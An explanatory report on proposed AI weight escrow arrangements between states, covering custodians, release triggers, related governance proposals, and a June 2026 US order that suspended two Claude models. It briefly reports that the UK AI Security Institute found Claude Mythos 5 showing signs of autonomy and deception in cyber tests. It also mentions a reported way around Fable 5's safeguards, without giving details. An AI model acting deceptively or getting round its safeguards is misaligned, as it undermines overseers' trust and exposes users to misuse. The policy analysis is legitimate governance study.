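# AI weight escrow: custodians, release triggers and the neutrality of the trustee

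## Model weights, escrow and the fear of being cut off

AI weight escrow is a proposed arrangement in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of an advanced AI model and gives it to named states if they lose access to the model. It is meant to let a country depend on a foreign model without having to trust the foreign government's promise that the service will continue. As of December 2026, no group of states appears to have set up such an arrangement.

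Interest in weight escrow comes largely from how concentrated the AI industry is. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Almost every other country reaches these models over the internet, on terms that a foreign company or its government can change. In June 2026 a US export order led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all its customers, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a Stanford FSI memo from a workshop held that month, the reaction abroad centred on fear of an American "kill switch".

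### What weights are

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculation that uses them. "Parameters" means much the same thing as weights. Training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models, adjusts the weights until the calculation turns a question into a useful reply. After that the weights stay fixed, and running the model, called inference, means putting new text through the same calculation.

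The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini generally keep the size of their models private. Outside estimates for the older GPT-4 range from about 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion weights, which *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) treats as only a rough order of magnitude. The size of open-weight models is easier to measure because anyone may download them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Most of them take up four bits, or half a byte, so the weights alone need roughly 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Lambda gives about 1.56 terabytes for the full set of files. A portable drive from an electronics shop can hold that much, so storage is the easy part of a weight escrow.

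### Using a model and holding a copy

Most users of a closed model have no access to its weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). The developer can monitor and limit that traffic, update the safeguards, revoke an account or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms or pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

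That paper treats the loss of control as a reason to keep the most dangerous models off the open internet. A foreign ministry that relies on a model will see the same list differently, because a provider that can shut out a criminal can also shut out the ministry. The ministry's contract will not help much. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that when a government orders a withdrawal, the customer usually has no contractual remedy, because the provider is obeying the law and has not failed at anything.

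*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an intermediate arrangement in which a licensed body in a partner state receives a model and sells API access locally. But once weights leave the developer, nobody can reliably recall them, whereas an escrow agent who wrongly pays out money can at least sue for its return. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly", and so could a copy that a custodian released by mistake.

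### What it takes to run a copy

Woodward and Rogoyski call having the weights "necessary but not sufficient". Kimi K3 is a good test case for what else a state would need, because many people have published their attempts to run it.

Anyone holding the weights first needs chips to run them. During inference the weights sit in the chips' fast memory, alongside working memory for every conversation in progress. Long inputs and many simultaneous users can double or triple the total memory needed, according to *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026). *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the open-source inference software project vLLM, reports that the model barely fits on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the B200 chips. Moonshot's launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) recommends 64 or more. The documentation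 for a rival program, SGLang's *Kimi K3*, also gives set-ups for AMD chips and Huawei's Ascend line. These alternatives matter because a government willing to withhold a model might also withhold chips.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for a single installation than headlines about data centres suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski put the power draw of a training cluster of 100,000 chips at 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same ratio, 64 chips would draw about 100 kilowatts. Serving a whole government and its power grids, hospitals and banks would take many such installations. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic inference capacity at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test, adapt and operate the models.

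Those people are hard to do without. The vLLM team had to redesign part of its memory management for Kimi K3, and it began before the weights were public. Even so, one user reported trouble running the model on Nvidia's older H200 chips in a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. One program loaded 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip where another needed about 103, which left too little working memory to be usable. A setting from the recommended recipe also caused an error because it works only on newer hardware. A ministry may not get past such faults without an experienced engineer.

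A closed model would be harder for outsiders to run. Moonshot wanted outsiders to run Kimi K3 and worked with them in advance, whereas the developer of a closed model has no such motive and has usually not published the design. A deposit of weights alone could leave the recipient with trillions of numbers and no description of how to compute with them. A usable deposit would have to include the developer's own inference software and instructions, and the recipient would need suitable machines already in place. Stauffacher (2026) says in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that donated hardware likewise achieves nothing without power, connectivity and engineers.

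### The parts of an escrow

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines an escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. House sales are a familiar example. The buyer doesn't want to pay before he owns the house, and the seller doesn't want to sign it away before she has the money, so the buyer pays an escrow agent. If the seller delivers the signed deed by the agreed date, the agent passes the money to her; otherwise, the agent returns it to the buyer. This lets the buyer and seller trade without trusting each other, as long as both trust the agent.

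| Part | House sale | Weight escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor | The buyer | The developer of the model |
| Deposit | The purchase money | A copy of the weights and the software to run it |
| Custodian | The escrow agent | The neutral body that holds the copy |
| Beneficiary | The seller | A state with a right to the weights |
| Release trigger | The seller delivers the deed | The state loses access that it was entitled to |
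| Release | The agent pays the seller | The custodian hands over the copy |

Weights held in escrow are released only if something fails, so they may sit untouched for as long as the arrangement lasts, whereas in a house sale everyone expects the trigger to occur. In software escrow, likewise, a supplier deposits its source code and the customer receives it only if, say, the supplier goes bankrupt.

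A weight escrow also involves two governments that have no counterpart in the table. The supplier state is the one whose law binds the developer and which could order a cut-off. The host state is the one where the custodian stores the weights. In a house sale, the buyer, seller and escrow agent all answer to the same courts. In a weight escrow, the beneficiary may have no court in which to challenge the supplier state, which may also have some power over the custodian.

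### Why a promise falls short

Escrow is of interest because it could support a bargain in which a state agrees not to build its own frontier models, or accepts safety rules it would otherwise resist, in return for assured access to someone else's models. Stauffacher thinks no binding regime on extreme AI risks will come about unless it includes access. He cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning, because much of the Global South thinks its Article IV promise to share peaceful technology has not been fully kept. Stanford FSI thinks the United States could trade frontier access for safety commitments, but reports that other countries often do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner.

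The difficulty arises even when the promise is made in good faith. In the game theorist's sense that Patell and Guest use, a promise is credible when keeping it will still be the rational choice at the time it has to be kept. They are concerned with a different promise (that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival), but two of their worries also apply here. A later government may not share the aims of the one that signed, and a penalty that looked heavy at signing may look trivial once the technology is worth far more.

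Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and Europe did so despite decades of alliance with the United States. Fear of losing access was probably not the only motive, since a satellite industry is valuable in itself, but a binding assurance of access might have saved some of that money.

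### A two-step game

A two-step game shows what an escrow is supposed to change. First, the beneficiary state decides whether to build its own model or rely on the supplier's. If it relies on the supplier's, the supplier state then decides whether to continue access or cut it off. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order and the rough size of the gaps between them matter.

| Outcome | Beneficiary state | Supplier state |
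|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary builds its own model | 4 | 2 |
| Beneficiary relies, access continues | 10 | 6 |
| Beneficiary relies, access ends, no release | 0 | 9 |
| Beneficiary relies, access ends, custodian releases the weights | 7 | 3 |

Without an escrow, we can solve the game by working backwards. At step two, the supplier state gets 6 by continuing and 9 by cutting off supply, because a cut-off gives it leverage over a state that has no alternative. It therefore chooses to cut. The beneficiary foresees this at step one and builds its own model, since that gives it 4 and being cut off would give it 0. The supplier then gets 2. With continued supply, the beneficiary would have received 10 and the supplier 6.

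If a custodian is certain to release the weights, a cut-off no longer deprives the beneficiary of much, and the supplier state loses both a customer and exclusive control of the weights. The supplier gets 6 from continuing access and 3 from cutting it off, so it continues. The beneficiary can safely rely on that access, and the weights stay in escrow.

If release happens with probability *p*, the supplier state expects 9(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 9 − 6*p* from a cut-off, which is more than 6 whenever *p* is below one half. The beneficiary would then expect 7*p*, which is less than 3.5, and would do better to build. If the custodian obeys the supplier state, *p* is zero, because the supplier can order the store to stay closed and then cut access. The result is the same as with no escrow, or worse if the beneficiary trusted the custodian and gave up its own programme, because it then gets 0 instead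 of the 4 it could have had.

The payoffs assume that a supplier state cuts access to gain leverage. A government that sincerely thinks a model is dangerous in foreign hands would rank release as the worst outcome, and would either refuse the deposit or put heavy pressure on the custodian. The released copy also becomes outdated as newer models appear. The beneficiary's 7 then falls and the supplier's 3 rises back towards 9, so the deterrent lasts only if the developer keeps depositing new versions.

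Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states can train frontier models, so most beneficiaries have no serious programme to give up. They would have to offer something else in return, and the Stanford memo mentions critical minerals, cheap energy and large markets. Escrow looks most plausible for a coalition, or a fairly rich state, that could build its own model but would prefer not to.

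A state that can fall back on an open-weight model loses less if a foreign supplier cuts it off. If that fallback is worth more than the state's own programme, the state may reasonably rely on the supplier with no escrow at all. Escrow has most to offer when open models lag well behind closed ones. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot released the weights in early November. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge but caution that the gap between open and closed models has fluctuated, and that China could restrict later generations.

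### Supply escrow and forfeit escrow

Escrow can back a promise in two ways. In a supply escrow, the kind described so far, the beneficiary receives the asset if the supplier cuts off access. In a forfeit escrow, the depositor loses the asset if it breaks its promise, whether or not anyone else gains. Patell and Guest propose a forfeit escrow in which the United States would hand money, other assets or computing resources to a third party and recover them only if it kept its commitments.

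Patell and Guest see three difficulties with using escrow to secure a promise, and these apply to model weights to different degrees. One is deciding when to return the asset, since the depositor could wait for the return date and break its promise the next day. They therefore look for an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner keeps using it, and suggest AI chips on foreign soil that the United States would operate remotely. Model weights already meet this requirement, because the owner can deposit a copy and keep using the original.

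The size of the deposit is another problem, because a sum that deters a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country rich. A supply escrow mostly avoids this problem, at least while the deposited copy is current, because the deposit is a copy of the model weights the supplier would be withholding.

Seizure is a harder problem in a supply escrow. A powerful depositor might take its assets back by force, and Patell and Guest answer that the custodian could destroy them at the first sign of an attack. Destruction works as a punishment, but in a supply escrow it would cut off the beneficiary, which is what the supplier state wants. The custodian therefore has to keep the weights intact and get them to the beneficiary while a much stronger government may be trying to stop it.

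### Four questions for any weight escrow

States and companies have entrusted source code, reactor fuel, gold and government data to outsiders, and a weight escrow would raise similar questions. The most basic is who could hold the weights. In the game, the custodian must be one that the supplier state cannot command, but any storage site is in some state's territory, where that state's courts and police can reach it.

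The parties would also have to agree which events release the deposit. A public order banning foreign users is easy to recognise as a trigger, but a steep price rise, a weaker version for foreigners or an unanswered licence application is much harder to judge.

Someone then has to decide whether the event has happened if the supplier state denies it. A decision to release is final in practice, but a long hearing leaves the beneficiary without the model in the meantime.

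Finally, the custodian has to protect the weights from theft, and an escrow adds another place they could be stolen from. Protecting weights against the most capable attackers is one of the hardest problems in AI security, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a successful thief gets the model's capabilities without doing any of the research.

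## Proposals to place AI weights beyond one state's control

No published proposal appears to describe a weight escrow between states in any detail. Woodward and Rogoyski come fairly close. They advise governments that depend on foreign models to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, remedies and "fallback purchase rights". But they don't say who would hold a copy of the model in case the assurances failed. Other writers have designed ways to keep weights, chips or data out of one state's hands. Most were addressing a different worry, such as one country seizing control of a very powerful AI, but their designs contain parts that a weight escrow would need.

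### Copies and keys in several countries

The closest design is the philosopher William MacAskill's, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He describes the note as work in progress and says its specifics are almost certainly off. He imagines a coalition of democracies jointly building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain.

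If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill's main concern is that the United States might take over the data centres once the AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have a kill switch for them.

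Opening the weights would take two thirds of the nine countries, or six, so the United States would need five partners. On a plain reading, six of its partners could also open them without it. But the voting rules would let the United States block any release. MacAskill treats a release as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes as well as the agreement of two thirds of the founders, and he gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, leaving 48 per cent for everyone else. If the United States cut its partners off, six of them might be able to recover the model but would probably breach the treaty by doing so. A weight escrow could not leave the supplier state with that veto.

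States that stayed outside the project and agreed not to train frontier models would receive equity and cheap but restricted API access. They would hold no part of the key, so they would still be relying on a promise.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes putting working copies of a model in partner countries from the start. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train the model and could then send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensees to stop them from passing the model on or retraining it for dangerous uses.

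This arrangement needs no release trigger, because member states already hold copies of the weights. A later cut-off would stop updates but leave the old copies running. However, the supplier accepts a constant risk of theft and misuse in every member state, whereas an escrow confines most of that risk to the store until the weights are released. Belfield is mainly concerned with the spread of dangerous models and expects the US government to make the final decisions, with its partners free to complain or leave.

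Special chips might make a foreign copy less risky for the supplier. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added security processor that can prove what the chip has computed or enforce rules on what it may compute. One of the many uses they suggest is for a leading state to share its models so that no country gets too far ahead. The recipient would run the model privately on its own chips. Those chips would prevent the recipient from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards, and the supplier could not withdraw the model afterwards.

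A beneficiary state might well prefer that to an escrow, since it could use the model from the first day. The harder part is making the leading state share. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which the chips would block deployment of a new model until its owner had shared it with the agreed states. They think this would be hard without a trusted third party acting like an escrow provider, presumably because a chip in one country cannot easily check that the right file has reached another. They think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, and that the owner could charge a market price.

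Governments that distrust each other would also have to trust the chips, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough. An attacker might need to break only one device to extract a powerful model. They also warn that one bloc could plant flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict another bloc's chips. Those flaws would again create a kill switch, but one that is harder to detect.

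### Deposits of money, chips and records

Patell and Guest do propose an escrow by name, but it is the forfeit escrow described earlier, in which the United States would put its own assets at risk. They offer partial remedies for its three difficulties (when the assets go back, how much is enough, and recapture by force):

- The custodian could keep the deposit until a set time after the United States reached some threshold in AI development, which would give other states a window in which to negotiate or catch up.
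- The deposit could grow with the American economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
- An aggressor would have to strike the custodian and the victim at the same moment, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

With weights, too, a supplier state that wants a cut-off to hurt has to neutralise the store before the custodian can act, and copies in several countries would make that harder. Patell and Guest call their mechanism speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

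*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre on neutral territory for checking compliance with a treaty on AI training. A state that has signed the treaty would bring encrypted records of its computations there. Software would check the records against the rules and report only the result, and the centre would then delete them. Patell and Guest consider the proposal similar to their own suggestion of keeping American chips abroad.

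So the neutral centre never keeps anything for long. A weight escrow would have to store its deposit for years, which is a harder security problem, but it could reuse some of the design, such as having both sides inspect the hardware and letting data leave only under encryption that neither side can undo alone. One variant gives further keys to neutral parties. Harack and colleagues also suggest several neutral sites in different jurisdictions, in case one runs into political trouble.

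### Data centres in exchange for access

Some of those most worried about a cut-off would prefer to address it through trade. Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier raises its prices, rations its computing capacity, or cuts the country off completely. Leicht argues that "you can't stockpile AI capability". A country can store a model's weights, but the model has to compute each answer on request, using chips that may belong to somebody else. An escrow would therefore help with a complete cut-off, but would do little about prices, or about rationing unless the country had enough chips of its own. The stored model would also age, and Leicht's *Cut Off* points out that cheap access to last year's capabilities is no substitute for the frontier when rivals and attackers have it.

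Anton Leicht proposes that countries exchange compute for access. A country offers American companies cheap energy and good terms for building data centres, and the companies guarantee it frontier models by contract. If a company breaks the contract, the country stops supplying power and the company loses its investment. If the US government orders a cut-off, it faces angry lobbying from its own technology companies. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, adds a term he calls commercial access parity: any model on sale in the United States must also be on sale in the partner country.

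This arrangement resembles a forfeit escrow without the custodian, because valuable American property is on the importer's territory and the importer can make it worthless. It is also much easier to start than a weight escrow, since it needs no neutral body or treaty and American companies already want places to build.

The weakness is that the penalty falls on a company, though a government may make the decision. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign revenue makes a withdrawal commercially unattractive, and that the June 2026 order went ahead anyway. However, the US government lifted it within three weeks, according to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026). Commercial pressure may shorten a cut-off that it cannot prevent, though it is unclear how much it mattered in this case. A parity clause would not have helped, since Anthropic suspended the two models for Americans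 too.

Leicht accepts that an importer cannot remove the risk of a complete cut-off. He suggests secure national data centres for the most sensitive work, and keeping a less advanced developer such as France's Mistral in business as a shared fallback for European allies. Escrow could be a further safeguard. After a cut-off, a country with a compute-for-access deal might still have its chips but no frontier model to run on them, and a deposit of weights would supply one.

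### Open models, which need no custodian

A government can already download an open-weight model and keep it. No producer state can switch that copy off, and the government needs no release trigger or custodian. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally, with enough chips to serve them, and regularly practising the switch from the foreign service. The government can also study an open model before it needs it, whereas an escrowed model might stay sealed until an emergency. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages among the benefits of open weights. For most government work, an open model is probably better than an escrowed one.

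It is less convincing for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference, and Moonshot has since released a stronger model. But the gap would have mattered to a state trying to find security flaws in its own power grid before an attacker does.

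Strong open models could also become scarce. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights as models become more dangerous. They add that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta issued a joint statement defending open weights.

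Some safety researchers also want to limit openness, as *MAIAM* proposes for the most dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. If governments adopt rules like these, the strongest models will no longer be publicly available, and those are the models a state might want held in escrow.

### A model of their own

A group of states could also train a frontier model together. Hatz and colleagues argue that this would guarantee the members access to their own models and give them influence over training, testing and the pace of development. An escrow offers nothing comparable, and if the supplier has trained a model badly, the custodian will release a badly trained model. There is evidence for this concern. Hatz and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models Europe had been anxious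 to get, showed alarming signs of autonomy and deception during cyber tests.

Whether such a group could reach the frontier is contested. Abecassis and colleagues point to five planned European data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, and note that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. They don't think the group would have to match American spending, because Mistral and China's DeepSeek got fairly close to the frontier for less.

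In *The Moonshot*, Leicht dismisses that hope, calling anything short of competing with proven methods "sovereignty theatre". He concedes, however, that the evidence increasingly supports the worst case, in which the frontier matters a great deal and the United States is unreliable. Reed, who wrote up the interview with Leicht, puts the cost of an allied frontier project at about $500 billion. That figure covers far more than one cluster, so the estimates are not directly comparable, but they reflect different views of how far ingenuity can replace scale.

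Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that Europe has roughly a tenth of the computing power that the United States has in operation for AI, and they expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. Distributed training, which spreads one training run over several data centres, would let countries pool their chips but would not increase the total. Nobody has yet shown that its newer forms work at the scale of the largest models.

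Even in a joint project, the finished weights have to sit in some member's data centre, and that member could shut the others out. States that build together may therefore still need a kind of escrow among themselves, such as MacAskill's split key.

### Why anyone would make the deposit

All of this leaves open why a developer would hand over its most valuable asset, or why its government would allow it.

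A developer's best reason to deposit its weights is probably to increase sales. Leicht warns exporters that if their offer feels untenable, importing countries may spend their money on their own models instead, even if those models are likely to fail. A deposit could make the offer easier to accept, as a guarantee does for an expensive machine.

There is some precedent for releasing weights on strategic grounds. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it wrote that broad access to them would help "expand democratic AI rails", as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts. Before the release, it retrained a model on sensitive material, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous the result would be. But OpenAI kept its flagship models closed, so the example shows only that a developer will release weights that matter less to it.

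A leaked flagship model would do far more damage. In *Cut Off*, Leicht says developers already worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He estimates that competitors who do this are six to nine months behind the frontier. Stealing the deposited weights would let them close that gap immediately. The developer would also need its government's cooperation. The June order required a licence before Anthropic could provide the two models to any foreign person, and a foreign custodian would presumably have counted as one. The deposit would therefore have to be in place before the dispute began.

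In the two-step game above, the supplier state gains from a deposit only if the beneficiary would otherwise build its own model. If the beneficiary cannot build one and must rely on the supplier anyway, a deposit lowers the supplier's best payoff from 9 to 6. With these payoffs, the supplier has the least reason to make a deposit for the states least able to protect themselves.

Some countries may have other ways to apply pressure. MacAskill suggests that those in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to supply China instead. Belfield also thinks that allies have some leverage, but doubts that East Asian states would use it fully, because they depend on the United States for defence. Forethought's note concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that they would become more plausible if AGI seemed close, because other countries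 would fear losing all their power. That may be right, but the United States would presumably value exclusive control more then too.

Whether a supplier government would consent to escrow also depends heavily on what it wants from its control over access. Leicht expects Washington to use that control, like other kinds of leverage, to win concessions on trade and security. A government with that plan would give up bargaining power by depositing the weights. One without such a plan would give up less, and its consent would give its partners some evidence that it didn't intend to use access as leverage. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government that feared misuse would also refuse. Harack and colleagues find that agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources are limited mainly by whether the recipient can show that it won't use them against the sender.

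A supplier could compromise by depositing an older or weaker model, but the beneficiary gains little unless that model is better than the best open one, which is free. Each new open release therefore narrows the range of models that are strong enough to be worth guarding and weak enough for the supplier to part with. The July tests suggest that this range was still wide in cyber work, but cyber ability is also what reportedly led Washington to restrict the two Claude models.

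## The June 2026 order that shut off two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

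### The cut-off

European bodies were still trying to get access when the order came. At the start of June, Anthropic was offering them an earlier model, Mythos Preview. On 1 June a spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said that Anthropic had offered access but that "the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). The next day Anthropic extended Glasswing to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including ENISA, according to CPO Magazine. But the agency was still negotiating on 18 June, according to *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (Leodex, 2026), a report on a little-known news site. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of Mythos 5 rather than a service it was already using.

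The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the company needed a licence "until further notice" before any export, re-export or transfer of the models to any destination or any foreign person, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

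The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had any warning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Its customers had no notice, and apparently neither did allied governments.

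Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later tested the technique in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

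### A return in stages

The models came back over five days, and American organisations came first.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | General users worldwide |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 30 June | US government lifts the export controls | US government lifts the export controls |
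| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | General users worldwide |

On 30 June, after the controls were lifted, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its domestic and international partners. A foreign partner could therefore have been without the model for a time even though no order forbade access. No order ever covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it only to a small set of approved customers (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). A release trigger that required a formal ban would have missed both cases.

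The public never learned what would have justified keeping the order in place. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the two sides settled through private letters and published no standard for imposing or lifting such an order. The 12 June letter was private until Bloomberg published it four days later.

### What the allies asked for

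The European Commission began assessing how the order affected users in the EU and complained of discrimination, Bertuzzi (2026) reports. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and a "trusted partner" (China Daily, 2026). French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat.

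Washington was meanwhile using the term "trusted partners" more narrowly. Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, exempted some "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The first letter made no exception for Britain, which had a better claim than most to special treatment because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

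By December 2026 the allies had Fable 5 back, but no public agreement appears to guarantee that they will keep it. The current arrangement is voluntary and comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Developers may show a new model to the US government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access (S&P Global, 2026). Allies may be among those partners but have no say in the selection.

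In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) rejects the idea that Washington used a kill switch against Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a real security concern, whether or not it was proportionate. The facts mostly support him. Americans lost access to the models too, and there is no sign that Washington asked its allies for anything in return for lifting the order.

The June order therefore fits poorly with the two-step game, which assumes that the supplier state wants leverage. A government worried about misuse would have had good reason to object to a deposit of Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so the custodian would have held most of what makes Mythos 5 dangerous. Some of Fable 5's safeguards are trained into the model, but the filters that block cyber requests are separate programs that anyone running the weights could leave out.

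### Why the law reaches weights more easily than access

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, sends such a letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letters are private and need no public consultation. BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

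The letter to Anthropic went much further. It relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

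Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export, since the user never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release of technology, though it predicts the government will argue that rivals can copy a model through distillation. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The Next Web reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued in June to have a federal court vacate the order.

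These objections would do little to protect a weight escrow. Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. If a state insisted on a deposit abroad instead of an API subscription, the government's legal case would go from its weakest to its strongest.

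Lutnick's letter covered nearly every step that an escrow would involve:

- Sending the weights from the United States to a custodian abroad is an export.
- Giving the custodian's foreign staff access to them inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the staff member's home country.
- Each updated version that the developer sends is a further export.
- Handing the weights to a beneficiary in a third country is a re-export, and handing them over inside the host state is an in-country transfer.

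Encrypting the deposit would probably only postpone the problem. Under section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations, sending an unclassified file abroad with strong end-to-end encryption does not count as an export, as long as nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But under section 734.19, anyone who knowingly hands over the key needs the same permission they would need to hand over the contents. A custodian with an encrypted copy and no key would therefore have to ask the US government for permission during the dispute.

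### From the diffusion rule to the rules now in force

For a while the United States had an export control specifically for model weights. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would presume that it should refuse licence applications, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

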